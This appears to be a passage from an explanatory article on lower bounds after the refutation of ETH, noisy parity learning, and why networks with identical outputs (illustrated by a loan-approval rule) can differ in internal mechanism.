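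Many bounds that assumed ETH can be repaired. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length s in time 2^(s^(1-ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't lower the exponent that far, so they are consistent with the hypothesis. Suppose a proof turns a 3-SAT formula of length s into another problem of length L = s^b. ETH ruled out solving that problem in time 2^(o(L^(1/b))), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(L^(1/b-ε)).

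The repair loses logarithmic factors in the exponent, which matters for bounds such as n^(log log n), where the whole exponent is no larger than such a factor. Brunner and colleagues' table of repaired bounds has no entry for decision tree learning, so an investigator who wants to fit the smallest tree to a model can't cite the table as evidence that the task is slow.

But losing a lower bound doesn't provide a fast algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for some classic problems on networks, such as finding the smallest set of points that touches every link. It finds no such algorithm for related problems in which the chosen points must also be connected to one another.

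#### The status of noisy parity

Much of the hardness of learning juntas rests on noisy parities, which are a separate case. ETH concerned worst-case formulas, while noisy parities come with random examples. The usual assumption is only that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them. It never required fully exponential time, and the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm already learns them in subexponential time, as described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still relied on this assumption in August 2026.

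Recent progress has been on an easier related problem, in which each example involves only k of the n features and errors become rarer as n grows. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) describes the common strategy, which is to look for a small group of examples in which every feature appears an even number of times, so that the features cancel and only the errors remain. If errors are rare, the decisions in such a small group nearly always multiply to +1, whereas random decisions would do so half the time.

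With k = 5, a thousand features and an error rate of about 0.6%, his improvement reduces the number of examples needed from roughly a million to 180,000, ignoring constant factors. The improvement doesn't extend to a fixed error rate such as 10%, and he describes the search for short cancelling groups as wide open.

### One spectrum, several mechanisms

Even with faster algorithms and more queries, Fourier analysis could not distinguish two networks that give the same output on every input, like the two exclusive-or programs mentioned earlier. Such networks have the same spectrum, influences, Shapley values and sufficient reasons, because all of these depend only on the outputs.

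The loan rule shows how different such networks can be. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the answers for income, guarantor and house, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". One network has a unit for "income and guarantor" and another for "income and house", and approves if either unit is on. The other has a single unit and approves if 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ is at least 3. The two networks agree on all eight applicants.

The two networks behave differently once someone changes them. Switching off the "income and house" unit in the first network leaves the rule "income and guarantor". If the only unit in the second network is switched off, no one is approved. If retraining raises the second network's weight on a house from 1 to 2, it begins to approve applicants who have a guarantor and a house but no income.

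The networks can also disagree on inputs that aren't bits. Suppose the lender starts to record a part-time income as 0.6. For a part-time worker with a guarantor and a house, the second network's total is 3.2, so it approves. If each unit in the first network turns on only when its two inputs add up to 2, both stay off and the network refuses. No one could predict this difference from the eight original outputs.

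Whether the mechanism matters depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know which changes would get her a loan today needs only the function the model computes. Someone who plans to modify the model, or to use it on a new kind of input, needs to know how it works, which requires examining the weights or intervening on individual units. Activation spectroscopy gives partial information about the mechanism by treating the units of an inner layer as the features. It shows which of those units the output depends on, but not how the remaining layers combine them.

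Even the premise that two networks have the same outputs is hard to verify by running them. If they agree on a million random forms of a hundred questions each, an investigator can conclude with 99% confidence that they disagree on fewer than five forms in a million, which could still be about 6 × 10^24 forms.
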